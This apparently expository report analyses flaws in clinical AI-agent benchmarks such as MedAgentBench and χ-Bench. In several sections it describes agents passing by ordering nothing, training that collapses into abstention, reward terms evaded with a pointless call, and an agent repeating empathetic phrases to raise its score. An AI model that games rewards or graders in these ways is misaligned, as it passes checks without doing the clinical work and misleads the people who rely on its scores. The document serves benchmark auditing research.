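In χ-Bench, the record check therefore failed nearly a quarter of the runs that the judge passed, and the judge failed over 60% of the runs that the record check passed. Using either one alone would have let many more runs pass. The split would be different in other benchmarks because it depends on how much each part tests.

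Requiring a run to pass both the record check and the judge can also fail more good runs, because a mistaken rejection by either one is enough to fail a run. If the record check wrongly rejected 5% of good runs and the judge wrongly rejected 6%, the combined test could wrongly reject up to 11%.

Only limited evidence shows how often χ-Bench's judge is wrong. A healthcare worker reviewed nine runs and agreed with the judge on 66 of 69 rubric decisions and on the overall outcome of eight runs. When Chen, Metelski and colleagues replaced the judge with another model, GLM-5.2, the score of the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, fell from 28.0% to 21.8%, while GPT-5.5's stayed at 20.9%. The original judge may have favoured an agent from its own model family, but GLM-5.2 could also be stricter on some kinds of answer.

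The low scores don't mean the tasks are impossible. Another healthcare worker, who had no part in building the benchmark, completed 13 of the 15 they attempted.

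## Can an agent pass without doing the clinical work?

An agent can pass many MedAgentBench tasks without opening a chart, because many patients need no order. In 2026 Mantravadi and colleagues measured this with a null agent, a program that makes no calls and immediately submits an empty answer. It passed 250 of 600 tasks (41.7%), which included the original 300 and the 300 that Chen and colleagues added in MedAgentBench v2.

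Each of these passes can be correct. If a patient's potassium is normal, the agent should order nothing, which is what the null agent does. The problem is that the benchmark contains so many such patients.

### Patients picked at random

Chen and colleagues wrote ten new task families and made 30 tasks for each by substituting a random patient's record number. The number of tasks that call for an order therefore depends on how common the problem is among the roughly 100 patients in the record. Mantravadi and colleagues found that 70% to 97% of the tasks in four of the new families require no action. The counts below are based on the number of tasks requiring action that they list for each family and the 30 tasks each family started with.

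| New task family | Order needed | No order needed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a urinary catheter that has been in place for over 48 hours | 9 | 21 |
| Stop drugs that can disturb the heart rhythm | 3 | 27 |
| Replace magnesium | 2 | 28 |
| Treat or retest an underactive thyroid | 1 | 29 |

An agent that ignored the thyroid results of all 30 patients would score 97% on the last family.

General agent benchmarks had this problem earlier. τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents for an airline and a shop, includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, and so does an agent that does nothing. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), such an agent passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*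 (2026) reports that an empty run satisfied 5 of the 115 shop tasks, a similar share. τ-bench has this problem even though it grades the stored database, so storing orders would not have prevented MedAgentBench from passing agents that do nothing.

A null score shows how much of a benchmark an agent could pass without doing the clinical work, but ordinary agents may rarely pass that way. Ghafouri ran the step checker on 587 runs that the original grader had accepted, all by two open models. The agent had decided against an order without looking up the lab result in only nine of them (1.5%). Nobody had trained these two models on the benchmark's own grades, and unearned passes do the most harm in that kind of training.

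### Training on free passes

Mantravadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task. In the standard version, which Knorr and colleagues also use, attempt *i* with reward *r*ᵢ gets the advantage

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

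Training then makes the choices in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a patient needs no potassium. The model orders nothing in three attempts, which each earn a reward of 1, and sends an order in the fourth, which earns 0. The mean reward is 0.75, and the normalized advantage is about +0.58 for each of the first three attempts and −1.73 for the fourth, so the model learns not to send an order.

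If the patient does need potassium but the model gets some field of the order wrong in all four attempts, every reward is 0. Each reward then equals the mean, so the model learns nothing. A weak model therefore gets a clear training signal from patients who need no order, but little or none from those who do.

The model's pass rate on the action branch fell to 0% within 200 training steps on the uncorrected tasks. Mantravadi and colleagues blame the benchmark's design, since the model had learned the easiest way to get reward in that environment.

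### MedAgentBench-v3

Their repaired version, MedAgentBench-v3, has 508 tasks. In each task family, they removed no-action tasks until these no longer outnumbered the action tasks. They also labelled every task by branch, documented some unstated format rules and fixed the date that one grader uses. By their count, 463 tasks require action and 45 do not, so the null agent passes 8.9% of them.

The reward for training has several parts, which add up:

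| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| The run passes the grader | +1.00 |
| The agent sends the right type of resource, or a correctly structured order | +0.10 or +0.25 |
| The agent sends an order when none is needed | −0.15 |
| The agent finishes without making any call | −0.20 |

The partial credit helps with the potassium problem above because a nearly correct order now scores higher than a badly wrong one. On its own, though, it would teach the model to order something for every patient, which the −0.15 penalty is meant to prevent.

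Let *q* be the share of tasks that an agent passes by ordering nothing. An agent that finishes at once has an expected reward of *q* − 0.20. If it makes one pointless call first, it avoids the penalty and its expected reward is *q*. If all the remaining tasks called for an order, an agent that always sends a well-structured order but never gets the details right would have an expected reward of 0.25(1 − *q*) − 0.15*q*.

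| Strategy | Original mix (*q* = 0.417) | MedAgentBench-v3 (*q* = 0.089) |
|---|---|---|
| Finish at once | 0.22 | −0.11 |
| Make one pointless call, then finish | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| Always send a well-structured but wrong order | 0.08 | 0.21 |

On the original mix, an agent that does nothing scores higher than one that orders badly, even with every penalty in place. This may be why the reward terms didn't prevent the collapse that Mantravadi and colleagues report despite their precautions. On the new mix the ranking reverses, and a model that tries to order can earn some reward while it improves. The break-even point is at *q* ≈ 0.18, so most of the protection comes from the change in the mix. The −0.20 penalty does little, because an agent can avoid it by making any call, even one unrelated to the decision.

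The table overstates how well an agent that always orders would do, since many of the "action" tasks are look-ups with no order to place. Mantravadi and colleagues also describe the reward inconsistently. In one passage, they apply the −0.15 penalty only to orders for patients who need none, but in another they also apply it to orders of the right type with the wrong clinical code. If the second description is correct, a failed attempt to help can score lower than doing nothing, so the agent still has some incentive to abstain.

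### Counts that do not add up

Removing tasks cannot fully explain the fall in the null agent's pass rate from 41.7% to 8.9%. The null agent originally passed 250 tasks, and the repair removed 92. Even if it had passed all 92, 158 passes should remain, but MedAgentBench-v3 reports 45.

The removal can be reconstructed from the published counts by assuming that every family started with 30 tasks and lost only its surplus no-action tasks. The listed action counts then give exactly 92 removed tasks and 45 remaining no-action tasks. Under v3's labels, the original 600 tasks included 137 no-action tasks, so the null agent's other 113 passes were on tasks labeled "action-required". Yet its pass rate on those tasks in v3 is 0%.

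None of the other listed corrections explains the gap. Better documentation can't affect an agent that never reads the task. The date fix should have moved four follow-up scans from the action branch to the no-action branch, which would raise the null score, but the v3 table still lists all 30 follow-up scans as action cases. The remaining possible explanations are the labels or a change to the graders that Mantravadi and colleagues don't describe.

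The action-required labels for the two original drug-replacement families look doubtful. Mantravadi and colleagues apply them to 14 magnesium tasks and all 30 potassium tasks, 44 in total, but Ghafouri counts only three medication orders in the whole original benchmark. A run printed by Chen and colleagues also shows that not every patient in the potassium family needs the drug. The patient's level is 4.1, above the threshold of 3.5, and the agent correctly orders nothing.

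The label may mean only that the agent has to do something, such as report the potassium level, which is what it means for the look-up tasks. But then it would be odd that 16 magnesium tasks are labelled no-action and no potassium tasks are. The labels may instead be wrong for patients who need no drug. If Ghafouri's count is right and the null agent passes the mislabelled tasks, they explain 41 of the 113 missing passes and leave 72 unexplained. The two papers on the newer tasks also disagree about labels. Chen and colleagues list the fifth new family under imaging, while Mantravadi and colleagues call it magnesium replacement.

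The missing passes affect whether the repair worked. If all 113 are still in the benchmark, its true null score is 158 out of 508, or 31.1%. An agent that finished immediately would then expect a reward of about +0.11 instead of −0.11, so the benchmark would still reward abstaining on average.

Much of this is easy to check, because a null agent needs no language model. Chen and colleagues have published their code, so anyone should be able to reproduce the original 250 passes. Checking the 45 requires the v3 labels and verifier. Mantravadi and colleagues' paper doesn't link to them, and their company, Centific, has only the abstract on its page about the study.

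### Scores on each branch

Mantravadi and colleagues ran each model once on every v3 task and reported the two branches separately. The scores below depend on the same uncertain labels.

| Agent | Action (463 tasks) | No action (45 tasks) | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 77.3% | 93.3% | 78.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 95.6% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 74.7% | 68.9% | 74.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 61.3% | 71.1% | 62.2% |
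| Mistral Large | 49.0% | 64.4% | 50.4% |
| Null agent | 0.0% | 100.0% | 8.9% |

They conclude that most of these models are better calibrated for holding back than for acting. The comparison doesn't test this fairly because the branches differ in difficulty. A no-action task mainly requires the agent to refrain from ordering, while an action task requires it to make the right decision and then get every tested field right. Also, 180 of the 463 action tasks are look-ups, such as a patient's age or average heart rate, where there is nothing to order, so failing them doesn't show excessive caution.

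If some potassium patients need no drug, the action score also counts runs in which the agent correctly ordered nothing. GPT-5.5 passed 97% of the potassium tasks, and an unknown share of those passes may be runs of this kind.

GPT-5.5's family scores also fall short of its total score. Multiplying each family's score by its number of tasks gives about 336 passes, or 73% of the action branch, but the total score of 77.3% would require 358. Gemini's family scores add up to about 336 passes too, compared with a reported 354. The table leaves out one thyroid task, which is too few to explain either gap.

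To correct for unearned passes, Mantravadi and colleagues subtract the null score from each total, which gives GPT-5.5 a net score of 69.8%. The subtraction removes 45 passes, but GPT-5.5 passed only 42 no-action tasks and may have earned many of those by reading the chart. Averaging the pass rates for action and no-action tasks would be better. An agent that ignores the chart and orders with probability *p* can pass at most a share *p* of the action tasks and 1 − *p* of the no-action tasks, so its average can't exceed 50%. On this measure, the null agent scores 50%, GPT-4o about 72% and GPT-5.5 about 85%. The measure works only if the tasks in the action branch really need an order.

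### Did the repaired benchmark teach the model to act?

Mantravadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 401 of the v3 tasks and tested it on the other 107, with four attempts at each. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model copies worked examples. A program wrote the examples by applying the known clinical rule to each chart, and 354 of its 401 attempts passed the verifier.

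| Version of Qwen3-8B | Average pass rate | Passed at least once in four | Passed all four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.6% | 21.4% | not reported |
| Reinforcement learning | 18.2% | 23.5% | 13.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.1% | 44.9% | 25.5% |

Reinforcement learning raised the pass rate by 1.6 percentage points, or about seven more passes in 428 attempts. Five of those came from a task that involves looking up and averaging a patient's glucose readings, with no order to place. Mantravadi and colleagues attribute the improvement on that task to the model learning the record's code for glucose. So the experiment gives almost no evidence that the corrected reward taught the model when to order a treatment.

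The model may have stopped using abstention as a shortcut, but the v3 results don't establish that. The paper doesn't report the trained model's results by branch, which is the measure that exposed the original collapse. The v3 run also lasted only 89 steps, whereas the collapse on the old tasks took up to 200.

Mantravadi and colleagues explain the weak gain mainly by the model's starting ability. It never passed ten of the 19 task types in the test before training, so GRPO had little or nothing to reinforce in its attempts at those. In about a fifth of the groups across the whole run, every attempt got the same reward, so the model learned nothing from them. Some tasks also require exact clinical codes, which a model is unlikely to find by trial and error. The worked examples supplied those codes. Mantravadi and colleagues recommend starting with such examples and then using reinforcement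 learning for the conditional decisions, but they haven't yet tested that combination.

Knorr and colleagues had much more success with the same base model and GRPO. After training, their agent, which answers questions and places no orders, got 77% correct. The best earlier agent, which used OpenAI's o4-mini, got about 50%. Their agent gains little by not answering, because the reward depends on a correct answer to each question. The two studies also differ in their tools and data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of free passes. But the 77% result does show that an eight-billion-parameter model can learn to work with FHIR charts from a simple pass-or-fail reward.

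The trained model's scores shouldn't be compared with those of the large models either, because Mantravadi and colleagues used a different interface for training. GPT-5.5 passed only about 16% of the training tasks through that interface.

### Ordering too much

The opposite shortcut is to order whenever an order might be needed. MedAgentBench-v3 does little to discourage this, because its cap limits only the no-action tasks. Of the 328 tasks that are not look-ups, 283 (86%) require the agent to write something, according to the published labels. GPT-4o failed 14 of the 45 no-action tasks, nearly a third, but those failures lowered its total by less than three percentage points. During training, an agent that orders for everyone would receive the −0.15 penalty on only 9% of tasks, an average penalty of about 0.013 per task.

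Whether a benchmark notices a surplus order depends on how its grader compares the agent's orders with the expected ones.

| Grader | What it compares | Effect of a surplus order |
|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench, when the patient needs nothing | All orders sent against an empty expected set | Fails the run |
| MedAgentBench, when the patient needs an order | Orders sent against a rule for that family | Unclear |
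| PhysicianBench code graders | New entries against one description | None, if the expected order is there |
| τ-bench | The whole final database against a reference | Fails the run |
| χ-Bench record check | Required results, plus changes outside the assigned case | Fails the run if it lies outside the case |

Ghafouri's planted errors support the first row. So does the potassium run that Chen and colleagues' agent failed because it booked an unneeded follow-up test. But Ghafouri didn't plant a surplus order next to a correct one, so the experiment doesn't show whether the second row is correct.

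PhysicianBench is the most vulnerable to over-ordering, because extra orders can help an agent pass its code graders but can't make it fail them. In the adrenal insufficiency task, an agent that referred the patient to every specialist would pass the cardiology checkpoint. The LLM judge might penalize this plan, but only if the agent described the referrals in the text the judge reads.

The strictest remedy is to compare the whole database. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* describes how τ-bench reduces the final database to a hash, a short code calculated from its contents, and compares it with the reference hash. When the researchers replayed a passing run with one database entry corrupted, its score fell from 1 to 0. An extra order would also change the hash.

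This method depends on the simulated tools working as described. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) audited the code behind four agent benchmarks, including tau2-bench, the successor to τ-bench. One of tau2-bench's telephone-company tools is supposed to refuse extra data for a suspended line, but the check is commented out. The researchers constructed 1,120 runs in which an agent topped up a suspended line. The evaluator rewarded every run, then failed the same runs after the researchers repaired the tool. None of the benchmark's reference solutions triggers this fault, so the audit doesn't show that the fault changed any published score.

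Exact comparison is also too strict for much clinical work. Two doctors may reasonably differ over whether to add a kidney test to a new prescription, and a hash would fail one of them. A grader could instead list both the required orders *E* and the optional ones *H*. If *N* is the set of orders the agent added, the run passes when

*E* ⊆ *N* and *N* ⊆ *E* ∪ *H*.

The first condition catches missing orders and the second catches unwanted ones. A full version would also have to count duplicate orders. Writing *H* is the hard part, because a clinician has to anticipate every reasonable addition.

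### Rewarding the questions as well as the result

Balancing the branches doesn't remove every incentive to skip the clinical work. If the reward penalizes lookups, training can teach an agent to do fewer of them even when it can't rely on a default answer. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (Murphy and Saenz, 2026) studied this with three small simulations: reviewing a repeat prescription, assessing chest or abdominal pain, and adjusting a blood thinner. The simulations have no FHIR record. The agent asks about one finding at a time, learns whether it is present, and then commits to an action.

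Each case has a hidden risk level *μ*. The final reward for taking action *a* after *n* questions is

*R* = *U*(*μ*, *a*) − 0.03*n*,

where *U* is a table of how good each action is at each risk level. An action worth 0.90 after three questions therefore earns 0.81. Because Murphy and Saenz wrote the simulations, they know every probability in them and can calculate the best possible sequence of questions. They call the program that follows it the oracle.

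With this outcome-only reward, GRPO gives every step in a run the same credit, so it can't single out the question that changed the decision. Murphy and Saenz compared it with a dense reward, which also pays for each informative question. They measured the agent's uncertainty about the risk level as entropy, and gave credit for each reduction Φ:

*R*(training) = *U*(*μ*, *a*) − 0.03*n* + λ(Φ₁ + Φ₂ + …).

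The weight λ sets how much information is worth. A repeated question reduces no uncertainty and earns nothing. They used the extra credit only in training and scored all versions with the original *R*. In a third version, they trained asking and deciding separately. These are the results for chest and abdominal pain, using MedGemma 4B, a small medical model:

| Training | Average score | Questions per case | Moderate-risk cases matched to the oracle |
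|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 2.5 | 26% |
| Outcome-only reward | 0.285 | 1.8 | 38% |
| Dense reward | 0.313 | 2.1 | 67% |
| Asking and deciding trained separately | 0.304 | 5.0 | 74% |

The last column counts a case if at least one of 12 attempts came within 0.03 of the oracle's reward, so it measures what the model can do at its best, not how reliable it is. The oracle averages about 3.9 questions per case.

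Outcome-only training raised the average score while the model asked fewer questions. In one simulated emergency, the oracle asked four questions, chose emergency treatment and scored 0.83. The outcome-only model's most common response was to ask one question and admit the patient to hospital, which scored 0.17. Such cases are rare, so they hardly affect the average. The test set has only two high-risk cases out of 60, and Murphy and Saenz treat the decline on them as an illustration. The 35 moderate-risk cases, which they tested after three separate training runs, provide better evidence for the dense reward, but the gain in average score is modest and the ranges for the two methods overlap.

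The dense reward didn't restore careful questioning, as the model still asked fewer questions than before training. Its effect also depends heavily on λ. In the blood-thinner task, a useful question reduces entropy by about 0.33 and costs 0.03:

| λ | Credit for a useful question, minus its cost | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (outcome only) | −0.030 | 1.4 |
| 0.03 | −0.020 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | +0.003 | 2.7 |
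| 0.2 | +0.036 | 4.1 |

The oracle asks an average of 3.0 questions per test case. At λ = 0.2, the reward for a typical question offsets its penalty whether or not the answer affects the decision, and the model asks too many questions.

The setting that came closest to the oracle's number of questions scored slightly worse than outcome-only training, at −0.036 against −0.012, and also scored lower on patients with a high risk of clots. Murphy and Saenz still classify the outcome-only model as exploiting the reward, because it asked a single question in 91% of its runs and tended to treat aggressively. But a quick policy with better results could simply be a good policy for this simulation. Murphy and Saenz respond that a fixed habit may fail when the cases change, which is plausible, but they tested only on new cases from the same simulator.

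The prescription task provides stronger evidence. After supervised training on examples of careful questioning, the model asked 2.8 questions per case. Outcome-only training then cut this to 1.3 and raised the average score from 0.318 to 0.431, but the score on high-risk patients fell from 0.195 to 0.032. The dense reward led to almost the same decline. The sizes of these changes are uncertain because there were only seven high-risk cases and one training run per method.

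Agents can also game rewards for the process. *Doctor-R1* (2025) describes a medical interviewing agent that was scored at each turn on eight qualities, including empathy. The paper reports that early in training the agent produced repetitive empathetic statements that raised its empathy score but conveyed little information. The developers found this by reading roughly 50 high-scoring conversations a day.

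In a FHIR record, the equivalent of an informative question is a GET request for the result that decides the order. MedAgentBench-v3 penalizes an agent for finishing without a call, but any call avoids the penalty, even a search for the patient's address. A stricter reward could withhold the pass unless the agent had fetched the deciding result, whether or not the patient needed the order, as Ghafouri's step checker does for finished runs. The null agent would then get no reward for a patient with normal potassium. An agent that fetched the level but ignored it would still pass on that patient, so the training set would also need enough patients with low potassium for ignoring the level to reduce the agent's reward.

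## How far can a single score be trusted?

An agent can read the right results, make a sound decision and still fail because the grader requires a format or code that wasn't in the task. A score can also rise because the agent has learned which reading of an ambiguous instruction a particular grader accepts. Most published scores come from one attempt at each task, so they don't show whether the agent would place the same order again.

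### Sound answers that fail

One of the new task families in MedAgentBench v2 requires the agent to report a patient's average heart rate over the past 6 hours and over the past 12. When a patient had no readings, Chen and colleagues' agent answered with a single −1, the benchmark's value for missing data. The grader required a pair, (−1, −1), and marked the run as failed, although the agent had correctly found no readings to average.

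The agent had good reason to send one number. The HbA1c tasks in the original benchmark also require two items, a value and its date, but the correct answer for a patient with no result is a single −1. The agent's prompt even lists `[-1]` as an example of a good answer. An agent can't work out from medical knowledge which convention applies to which task.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) counts a task as faulty if something an agent needs in order to pass is not in the prompt, the files it receives, or standard knowledge of the field, even if the agent also made mistakes. A rubric in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) rates unclear answer formats from 0 to 3. A format that fails an agent despite correct reasoning gets a 3, and the heart-rate tasks fit that description.

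The rule that a drug's route must be a plain word is arguably worse, because an agent that follows standard FHIR would use the wrong format. Mantravadi and colleagues found undocumented rules in three of the 20 task families and added them to the task text in MedAgentBench-v3. This doesn't seem to have fixed the heart-rate tasks, since each of the six models they tested still failed all 30. Five of the six passed every average-glucose task, so they could evidently calculate an average. If no answer can pass the heart-rate tasks, no agent can score above 94.1% on v3.

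Another grader made mistakes because it used the wrong date. Its task family asks the agent to order a new CT scan for a patient with kidney cancer if the last scan is more than three months old. The simulated record is set in November 2023, but the grader calculated the scan's age from the actual date of the benchmark run. In a run in late 2025, it treated a scan from October 2023 as about two years old and required a new scan for a patient who didn't need one.

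Mantravadi and colleagues found that this error misclassified 4 of the 30 cases, and they fixed the date in v3. But v3 still labels all 30 as needing a scan, and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large each failed 4 of the 30 scan tasks, the same number that the wrong date affected. The error may remain in v3, although the paper doesn't list the failed tasks and the match could be a coincidence.

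A grader may also retrieve more of the chart than the agent does. Chen and colleagues limited agents to 200 results per search, while the graders could retrieve 5,000, so an agent could average every reading it received and still get the wrong number. Mantravadi and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they wrote a program to generate correct runs. The program received fewer entries than the grader when it requested results sorted by date, so they left out the sorting.

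No model passed more than 40% of the tasks that ask for a patient's most recent glucose reading, one of the simplest requests in the benchmark. This might be partly because an agent looking for the latest result would naturally sort by date, but Mantravadi and colleagues suspect the answer format instead.

#### The score of 27.6%

Format had its largest effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The harness rejected most of its responses, and its results by task family look like the effect of a formatting fault. The model passed all 30 record-number look-ups and 97% of the tasks in each of the orthopaedic referral and potassium families, but it passed none in most other families.

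A score of 27.6% on 508 tasks means about 140 passes, but the harness accepted only 111 of Sonnet's 554 responses. At least 29 passes must therefore have come from runs in which the harness accepted no response. Sonnet also passed 30 of the 45 tasks that required no action, so the harness may have treated a rejected response as a decision to order nothing. If so, the format fault added some passes to Sonnet's score but prevented many more.

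Scores from different harnesses are hard to compare for the same reason, as GPT-5.5's low pass rate in Mantravadi and colleagues' training interface showed. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of open medical benchmarks, includes a rerun of MedAgentBench v2 in another harness. The models ranked in an unexpected order, and *Medmarks* cautions that the harness may have affected the GPT models' results.

### One code for two different orders

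The orthopaedic referral tasks in MedAgentBench use the code 306181000000106, which is supposed to come from SNOMED CT, an international catalogue of numbered clinical terms. Mantravadi and colleagues give the same code for a naloxone prescription in their v3 paper.

The naloxone task is to check that every patient with an active opioid order also has an order for naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, and to add one if it is missing. The task context printed by Chen and colleagues specifies a 4 mg nasal spray and contains no SNOMED code. A nasal spray also belongs in a MedicationRequest, but Mantravadi and colleagues describe a ServiceRequest as correct, as it would be for a referral. Somebody may have confused the task with orthopaedic referral, which is family 8 of the original tasks, because naloxone is family 8 of the new ones.

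The confusion could be in the paper or in the verifier, the program that grades v3. If it is in the verifier, a correct naloxone prescription fails and an agent could pass by ordering an orthopaedic referral. If it is only in the paper, the scores are unaffected, but the paper's explanation of them is wrong.

Mantravadi and colleagues also report conflicting scores. They write that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0% on naloxone, and they use this as evidence that models can't guess an exact code. But in their table, both models passed all 20 naloxone tasks that required an order.

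The table is probably right, because GPT-5.5's scores by family already add up to fewer passes than its total score implies, and removing 20 naloxone passes would widen that gap. To get those passes, the model almost certainly didn't attach the code for an orthopaedic referral to a naloxone nasal spray order each time. So the verifier probably accepts an ordinary naloxone order, and the mistake is probably in the text.

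Mantravadi and colleagues report that reinforcement learning reduced Qwen3-8B's pass rate on naloxone from 20.8% to 16.7%, and conclude that training had overwritten the model's memory of the code. Two problems weaken this part of the paper's argument about training. With six test tasks and four attempts at each, the change is from five passes to four. Some or all of those passes could also come from patients who needed no naloxone.

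#### Is the referral code real?

The last digit of a SNOMED CT code is a check digit, which software calculates from the other digits using the Verhoeff algorithm to catch typing errors. For 30618100000010, the algorithm gives 8, not 6, so 306181000000106 can't be a valid SNOMED CT code for an orthopaedic referral or anything else.

There is a valid SNOMED code for this referral, 183545006, "Referral to orthopedic service". Its check digit is correct, and it appears in AND Steward's *Coordination of Care by a Nutrition Professional SNOMED CT* (2020), a list of codes for use in US health records. An agent that looked up and used this code would fail a grader that accepts only the benchmark's number. A server that validated SNOMED codes would accept the agent's referral and reject the one the grader requires.

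Five of the six models in the v3 test passed all or nearly all of the referral tasks, and the sixth passed 87%. The models most likely copied the referral code from the prompt, since MedAgentBench supplies the relevant codes with its tasks and small models in the study by Bellibatlu and colleagues posted the same invalid number. Mantravadi and colleagues suggest instead that the models had seen the code in their training data.

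Requiring an exact code is fair if the prompt contains it, although the grader then tests copying more than clinical knowledge. If the prompt leaves the code out, a fairer grader would accept any code on a list that clinicians have reviewed.

### Learning the task or learning the grader

Published scores on MedAgentBench rose quickly. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for all three of these results:

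| Test | Tasks passed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original 300 tasks, without memory | 273 | 91.0% |
| Original 300 tasks, with memory | 294 | 98.0% |
| 300 new tasks | 266 | 88.67% |

The original paper's best score was 69.67%, achieved by Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, so the rise to 91.0% reflects a change of model as well as the new prompt and tools.

Chen and colleagues improved the agent by studying how earlier agents had failed on this benchmark, and some of the grader's conventions ended up in the prompt. For example, the prompt tells the agent that in an instruction of the form "If X, then do Y, and also do Z", both Y and Z are conditional unless Z is clearly independent. The grader applies the same rule to the potassium task, where it expects the follow-up test only if the level is low.

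#### How the memory works

To create the memory, Chen and colleagues randomly selected five tasks the agent had failed from each family. For each failure, a language model received the task, the agent's response, the grader's output and the agent's current prompt. It had to consider what the evaluation function tests, work out why the response was wrong, and write a correction of one to three sentences. The agent's prompt then included every correction, whatever the task.

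The HbA1c instruction doesn't say what to do when the chart holds no result. The agent learned to answer −1 and order the test in that case, but this correction reflects the benchmark designers' choice rather than a medical rule. Whether the test is needed depends on the patient. A clinician might order it for someone with signs of diabetes but not for someone who came in with a broken wrist.

The potassium correction makes more clinical sense. A repeat test the next morning is useful after replacing potassium, but less useful when the level was already normal. But the wording was ambiguous, so an agent that booked the test for every patient may have interpreted it differently from the grader rather than lacked medical judgment.

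With memory, the agent passed all 60 tasks in these two families. Memory added 21 passes overall, raising the score from 91% to 98%, and Chen and colleagues saw the largest gains on the more complex tasks. Much of the increase therefore probably came from learning which interpretations of two ambiguous instructions the grader accepts as correct.

Testing the agent on held-out tasks doesn't rule this out, because the 30 tasks in a family share one instruction and differ only in the patient, so a correction about the wording works for all of them. The final score may also include the tasks that produced the corrections. Chen and colleagues report 96.67% for the four hardest families, which is 116 of the 120 tasks in those families.

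A better test would be to rewrite both instructions so that each has only one reading, then run the agent with and without memory. Any remaining gain could not come from the grader's interpretation.

#### The case that the agent generalizes

Chen and colleagues argue that the agent did more than memorize answers. When they added the HbA1c correction to the prompt and reran the potassium tasks, the agent stopped booking follow-up tests for patients with normal potassium, even though no correction had mentioned potassium. They suggest that the agent had picked up the "vibe" of the instructions, or how this user tends to phrase conditions.

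One detail supports them. The HbA1c correction tells the agent to order a test in more cases, while the potassium tasks improved because the agent ordered fewer. A general push towards ordering would have made the potassium results worse. But Chen and colleagues report no repeated runs of this comparison, and the prompt already contained the line about conditional instructions, so the improvement could be partly due to chance.

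The 300 new tasks are stronger evidence. OpenAI's o3 model proposed tasks after reading two patients' charts, the agent's tool list and ten tasks from the original benchmark. A physician chose the ten most clinically relevant, and a co-author who hadn't seen them ran the agent without changing it. The agent scored 88.67%, 2.3 points below its 91.0% on the original tasks. Chance could explain a gap that small between two sets of 300 tasks, and overfitting to the original tasks would normally cause a larger drop.

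The paper doesn't state whether the agent had its memory during this test. If it did, the right comparison is with 98.0%, and the drop is 9.3 points. The new tasks also resemble the old ones, because o3 used ten of the originals as examples. Many of the new patients need no order, as the null agent's results showed, so the score is a weaker measure of how well the agent places orders.

Chen and colleagues' third, practical argument is that doctors' instructions are often brief and ambiguous, and that a new employee also learns from correction what a particular doctor means by "check labs". An agent that can do this would be useful. But a hospital's agent would learn from the doctor who gave the instruction, while this one learned from the program that would later grade it. Chen and colleagues themselves want physicians to review an agent's memories in case it learns a false rule.

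#### Memory without the grader's output

A second study tested memory that didn't come from the grader. In *Empowering Locally Deployable Medical Agent via State Enhanced Logical Skills*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had an LLM judge assess each step of an agent's practice runs and turn it into a general rule, without patient identifiers or specific values. At each step of a new task, the agent received the most relevant rule. This raised Qwen3-30B's score on MedAgentBench from 48.66% to 71.33%, or 68 more passes, without changing the model's weights.

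Yang and colleagues attribute most of the original failures to formatting errors and unfamiliar local rules. In support of this, the share of tasks that Qwen3-30B finished without a technical failure rose from 85% to 100%, so up to 45 of its 68 extra passes could come from tasks it previously failed to finish. Learning to operate the record system is a real improvement, but it isn't evidence of better clinical decisions.

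A rival memory method, A-Mem, which Yang and colleagues say retrieves raw accounts of earlier runs, reduced the average score of three models from 41.22% to 30.44%. Yang and colleagues tested only on MedAgentBench, so their results don't show whether the learned rules would help in another record system.

### The same task, run five times

MedAgentBench gives an agent one attempt at each task because a single wrong order can harm a patient. Bellibatlu and colleagues argue that this risk is a reason to repeat each task, since one attempt can't show whether a wrong order would recur. Their study, published in September 2026, reruns tasks to look for differences between attempts.

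They took the first ten tasks from each of the five families that can involve an order or another entry in the record. Two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, attempted each of the 50 tasks five times at two temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next word. At 0.05 the model nearly always picks the most likely word, while 0.7 allows much more variation.

Bellibatlu and colleagues then compared the orders as well as the verdicts, leaving out tasks in which the model never ordered anything.

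| Number of tasks | Qwen3-4B, 0.05 | Qwen3-4B, 0.7 | Llama-3.1-8B, 0.05 | Llama-3.1-8B, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An order in at least one run | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Orders differed between runs | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Order present in some runs, missing in others | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Different code, value, drug or dose | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Orders differed, but all five verdicts agreed | 3 | 10 | 3 | 22 |

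At the higher temperature, Llama never placed the same set of orders in all five runs of a task. Some differences were technical, such as an order sent to the wrong address, but 28 tasks had differences in clinical content. In one task, the agent had to record a blood pressure of 118/77. One run stored "118/77" under the code for systolic pressure (the higher number). Another stored 118 under the code for diastolic pressure (the lower number), and a third stored 77 under the diastolic code.

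In the 26 tasks where Llama placed an order in some runs but not in others, 72 runs contained no order. The agent declared that it had finished in 61 of those, so missing orders were usually not the result of a crash or a time limit. Some of these runs may have been right, because three of the task families include patients who need no order.

#### What the grader notices

In 38 tasks across the four columns, the orders differed but the verdict stayed the same. The agent failed all five times in 36 of them. The grader was right to fail those runs, but the score doesn't show that the agent failed in different ways. In the other two, the agent passed every time and the orders differed only in the wording beside an identical code, such as "orthopaedic surgical referral" and "orthopedic surgery referral".

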